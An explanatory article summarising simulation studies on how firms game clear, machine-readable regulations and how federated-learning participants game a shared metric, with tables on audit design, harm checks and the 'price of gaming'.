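Under an approach called Rules as Code, governments write regulations in a form that software can check. A firm can then use the code to test whether it complies, but also to work out exactly how much risk the law allows. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated a market of 80 firms to study the second use.

Each firm's conduct carries some risk, and the law sets a limit on it. The regulator sees a risk score instead of the true risk, and the score is noisy when the rule is vague and accurate when the rule is clear. Firms game the rule by moving as close to the limit as they can or by using loopholes, but none of them falsifies its score. They learn by trial and error which of seven strategies pays best, and they copy profitable rivals. The table describes four of the strategies.

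| Strategy | Target distance below the limit | Cost to the firm | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compliance | 0.120 | 0.145 | 0.060 |
| Staying right at the limit | 0.008 | 0.042 | 0.165 |
| Using a loophole | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.205 |
| Open violation | −0.030 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

A firm that uses a loophole keeps its risk five times as far below the limit as a firm that stays just under the limit, but it does more harm. An audit that only compares risk with the limit would pass both firms.

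The simulation covers five regimes, with 30 runs of each. A firm counts as near the limit if its risk is no more than 0.045 below the limit. The figures are averages over the last 30% of each run.

| Regime | Near the limit, true risk | Near the limit, risk score | Over the limit | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rules, never updated | 36.7% | 28.1% | 22.3% | 0.175 |
| Clear rules, never updated | 41.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% | 0.202 |
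| Clear rules, updated when problems rise | 40.9% | 39.9% | 22.4% | 0.194 |
| Clear rules, regulator that learns by trial and error | 38.2% | 37.5% | 18.5% | 0.183 |
| Clear rules, anti-gaming design | 38.0% | 37.3% | 21.1% | 0.177 |

In the simulation, when a regulator replaced vague rules with clear ones, the measured share of firms near the limit rose by about 12 percentage points. The true share rose by about four points. The rest of the measured increase came from a more accurate score, which identified firms that had been near the limit all along. The rise in recorded cheating in British driving tests is similarly ambiguous, because it could reflect more cheating, better detection, or both.

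The clear rules made the score more accurate, but harm still rose by 15%. Some of this increase follows from the model's assumption that clear rules also let firms adjust faster and copy each other more readily. When only the score's precision changed and everything else stayed as it was under vague rules, 37.6% of firms were near the limit, compared with 41.3% when clear rules had all their assumed effects. Better measurement alone did little to change conduct. Whether clear rules would cause real firms to crowd the limit depends on whether they also speed up adjustment and copying.

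### Random audits and a check on harm

Updating the rules reduced harm slightly but left almost as many firms near the limit, because many moved close to the new limit. The regulator that learned by trial and error had the fewest violations, but it changed its rules about 13 times as much as the one that made ordinary updates. Firms and courts would struggle to keep up with that much change.

The anti-gaming design adds two features to ordinary updates. The regulator randomly varies how close to the limit a firm must be to trigger an audit, and intervenes when a delayed and noisy measure of actual harm is too high. A separate set of 12 runs per design tested what each feature contributed.

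| Design | Chance of an audit | Near the limit, true risk | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 12% | 38.3% | 0.177 |
| No random variation | 12% | 38.9% | 0.179 |
| No check on harm | 12% | 39.7% | 0.197 |
| Neither feature, more audits | 16% | 40.8% | 0.196 |

Most of the benefit came from the check on harm, which, unlike an audit of compliance with the limit, can catch firms that use loopholes. Removing the random variation made little difference, perhaps because the regulator already chose which firms to audit at random, so no firm could plan around an inspection.

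The comparison equalizes the number of audits but not the total effort. Interventions rose from 4.1% under fixed clear rules to 9.8% with the anti-gaming design, mostly because of the harm check. A real regulator would have to pay to measure harm and to intervene more than twice as often. The harm would also have to show up soon enough and be traceable to a particular firm.

The costs, harms and penalties don't come from a real industry. The link between clear rules and crowding held when the researcher varied seven settings together, in 96 combinations. But the anti-gaming design's effect on crowding disappeared when "near the limit" meant within 0.080 instead of 0.045, because the wider band also includes firms that comply with some room to spare. The design's reduction in harm doesn't depend on that definition, and it was slightly larger in a version with high penalties.

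That version also exposes a weakness in the model. Even with high penalties, firms under fixed clear rules chose open violation 48.5% of the time, though fewer were over the limit at any moment because conduct changes gradually. Breaking the law is so profitable in this market that the results may be due as much to weak enforcement as to the clarity of the rules.

Random audits and harm checks also raise a legal problem, because a firm needs to know what the law requires. He recommends using chance to decide whom to inspect but never what counts as a violation. A harm check should normally start a review, in which the firm is given reasons and a right to respond, rather than lead straight to a penalty.

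### When the firm knows the schedule

Many real audits follow a calendar, so the organisation being audited can time its misreporting. It might exaggerate its figures, report bad news late, choose a flattering definition or leave some people out of the count.

Suppose an online platform has to report each month what share of harmful posts it removes within a day, based on a random sample of 1,000 posts. The true share is 50%, but the platform reports 56%. The regulator must audit the platform's full records to find out the true share for a month. The report's margin of error is about three percentage points, so an audit will expose the six-point exaggeration.

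The table shows how many false reports per year escape an audit under three schedules, assuming the platform keeps exaggerating even after the regulator catches it.

| Schedule | Platform exaggerates every month | Platform knows the schedule and avoids audits |
|---|---|---|
| Every third month | 8 | 8 |
| Four months, drawn at random in advance | 8 | 8 |
| Months 5 and 9, plus every month after a false report comes to light | 4 | 10 |

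The suspicion-driven schedule misses half as many false reports as the others when a platform exaggerates every month. It uses eight audits instead of four, but an honest platform would normally face only two. It is slower to catch the exaggerating platform, first doing so in month 5, compared with month 3 for the fixed schedule and, on average, between months 2 and 3 for the random one.

A platform that knows the schedule can report truthfully in the audited months and exaggerate in the rest. The suspicion-driven schedule then becomes the worst of the three, because the two planned audits find nothing wrong and the regulator never adds more. The random schedule is no better than the fixed one, because the platform has seen the dates.

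The regulator can avoid this by making a new random draw each month, with a one-in-three chance of an audit. The average is still four audits a year, but there is no list of dates that could leak. A platform that exaggerates every month has less than a 1% chance of escaping every audit. One that exaggerates only once has a two-in-three chance of escaping, so the penalty also matters. If a false report is worth £20,000 to the platform, a fine of more than £60,000 makes exaggerating unprofitable on average. No fine would deter a platform that knew the dates. The regulator can still gain from committing in advance, as the evaluator in Frankel and Kartik's model does, if it commits to the odds of an audit rather than the dates.

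More audits also mean more false accusations. If each audit has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest report, an honest platform audited four times a year has a 19% chance of at least one false accusation that year, and one audited 12 times has a 46% chance. With four audits, the regulator could bring the yearly risk back to about 5% by ignoring gaps smaller than about four points, and it would still catch an exaggeration of six points.

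Better timing doesn't help if each report rests on too little evidence. With a sample of 100 posts, the margin of error is nearly ten points, so a six-point exaggeration could look like chance in every audit. A minimum sample of about 300 would solve this, but it would penalise small platforms that really do have few posts to report. The regulator could instead combine the results of several audits, which would average out honest errors but not a steady exaggeration.

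### A small gap and a large loss

An audit may find only a small gap between a report and the truth even when gaming has done great damage, as a simulation of federated learning shows. In federated learning, several organisations train one AI model without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them.

Kim, Jeong and Oh (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, simulated a system in which a server rewards participants according to a shared metric. Some participants concentrate on data that raises the metric and neglect other data that matters to the model's users. The server can't observe how the participants trained, nor can it observe welfare, meaning how well the model works for the users.

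| | Nobody games | 30% of participants game |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 0.952 | 0.358 |
| Welfare | 0.952 | 0.325 |
| Share taking part | 0.952 | 0.638 |

With gaming, the metric overstates welfare by only 0.033. To measure the damage, Kim and colleagues define a price of gaming:

price of gaming = (welfare without gaming − welfare with gaming) / welfare without gaming

This gives (0.952 − 0.325) / 0.952, or about 66%. The gap compares two numbers from the same gamed system, while the price compares that system with one in which nobody games. The two measures are related:

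loss of welfare = fall in the metric + rise in the gap

Here, welfare fell by 0.627 and the metric fell by 0.594, so the gap between them grew by only 0.033. In the simple model, the gap includes the points that gaming adds to the score (kG), but not the true quality (Q) that gaming destroys.

With gaming, the metric fell by 62% and participation by a third, so neither would look healthy to anyone who had seen the earlier figures. Kim and colleagues suggest that both would still look healthy, but the loss would be hidden only from an overseer who had never seen the system without gaming or who looked only at the gap.

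Trying to close the gap can reduce welfare. Kim and colleagues moved weight in the metric from public tests to private ones, which they assumed participants could not game directly. As the weight on public tests fell from 100% to 20%, the gap narrowed from 0.058 to 0.011, but welfare fell from 0.341 to 0.309 and the price of gaming rose from 64% to 68%. The setting with the smallest gap also had the lowest welfare, so the gap would have misled an overseer who used it to choose a setting. The researchers think participants saw less reward for honest work, and fewer of them took part.

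Making penalties five times as severe raised welfare only from 0.316 to 0.340, far below the 0.952 that the system achieved without gaming.

The researchers chose the share of participants that gamed and gave them fixed strategies, so the 66% figure is not an estimate for any real system. Without gaming, the metric, welfare and participation were all exactly 0.952, and three such different quantities would hardly ever match in practice.

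### A large gap and a small loss

The researchers also trained a real model on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The public metric covered five categories, and they defined welfare as accuracy on the other five. Nine of the 30 participants gamed the metric by discarding or playing down their pictures from the untested categories.

| | Nobody games | 30% of participants game |
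|---|---|---|
| Public metric (five tested categories) | 86.8% | 97.2% |
| Welfare (five untested categories) | 89.8% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy on all ten categories | 87.7% | 88.8% |

The gap was now 11 percentage points, more than three times as large as in the first simulation, but gaming reduced welfare by only 4%. Most of the gap came from a rise in the metric.

Just over half of the 10.4-point rise in the metric was a real gain that carried over to pictures outside the public test. The standard test set has equal numbers of pictures in every category, so the other two rows imply that accuracy on new pictures from the tested categories rose from about 85.6% to 91.4%.

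Whether gaming did any harm depends on the definition of welfare. If all ten categories matter equally, accuracy rose by about one point and the price of gaming was slightly negative. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of definition is a value judgement. Under their own definition, the metric still rose and welfare still fell when they changed the share of gaming participants to 20% or 40%, and when they left different categories untested, though the size of the welfare loss changed with the share.

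Gaming did less damage when the metric included more of what matters. In a related set of runs, gaming lowered accuracy on the untested categories by 5.2 points when the metric ignored them and by 2.9 points when they made up 60% of it. Similarly, in the market of 80 firms, the harm check, which measured the outcome, worked better than making audits less predictable. But an outcome measure can also become a target, and neither simulation let participants learn to falsify it.

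### What an audit can't supply

To calculate the price of gaming, an overseer needs to know current welfare and what welfare would be without gaming. An audit can estimate current welfare. Kim and colleagues tested this by checking the model's accuracy for only some of the participants. When they audited a tenth of them, the estimated price typically varied by about 2.2 percentage points from one random selection to another, which is a lot when the true price is around 4%. Auditing half of them cut the variation to 0.6 points.

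The second quantity is harder to obtain. The researchers reran the training with every participant honest, which a real overseer can't do. They suggest that an overseer use a test version of the system or compare results before and after a rule change, though other things may change at the same time. In one experiment, they added random noise to the participants' updates, as developers sometimes do to protect privacy. The price of gaming rose from about 5% to 11%, but the welfare lost to gaming rose only from 0.054 to 0.063. Most of the increase in the price of gaming came from the noise, which lowered accuracy even when everyone was honest.

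A system in which everyone is honest is also not always a good benchmark. In an experiment with handwritten digits and letters, the server defended against sabotage by giving less weight to suspicious updates. Welfare was 0.38 when no participants tried to sabotage the model and 0.50 when some did, a price of gaming of −32%. Kim and colleagues warn against concluding that gaming is beneficial. A negative price can mean the system was performing badly before anyone gamed it, for example because the defence was suppressing useful updates from honest participants.
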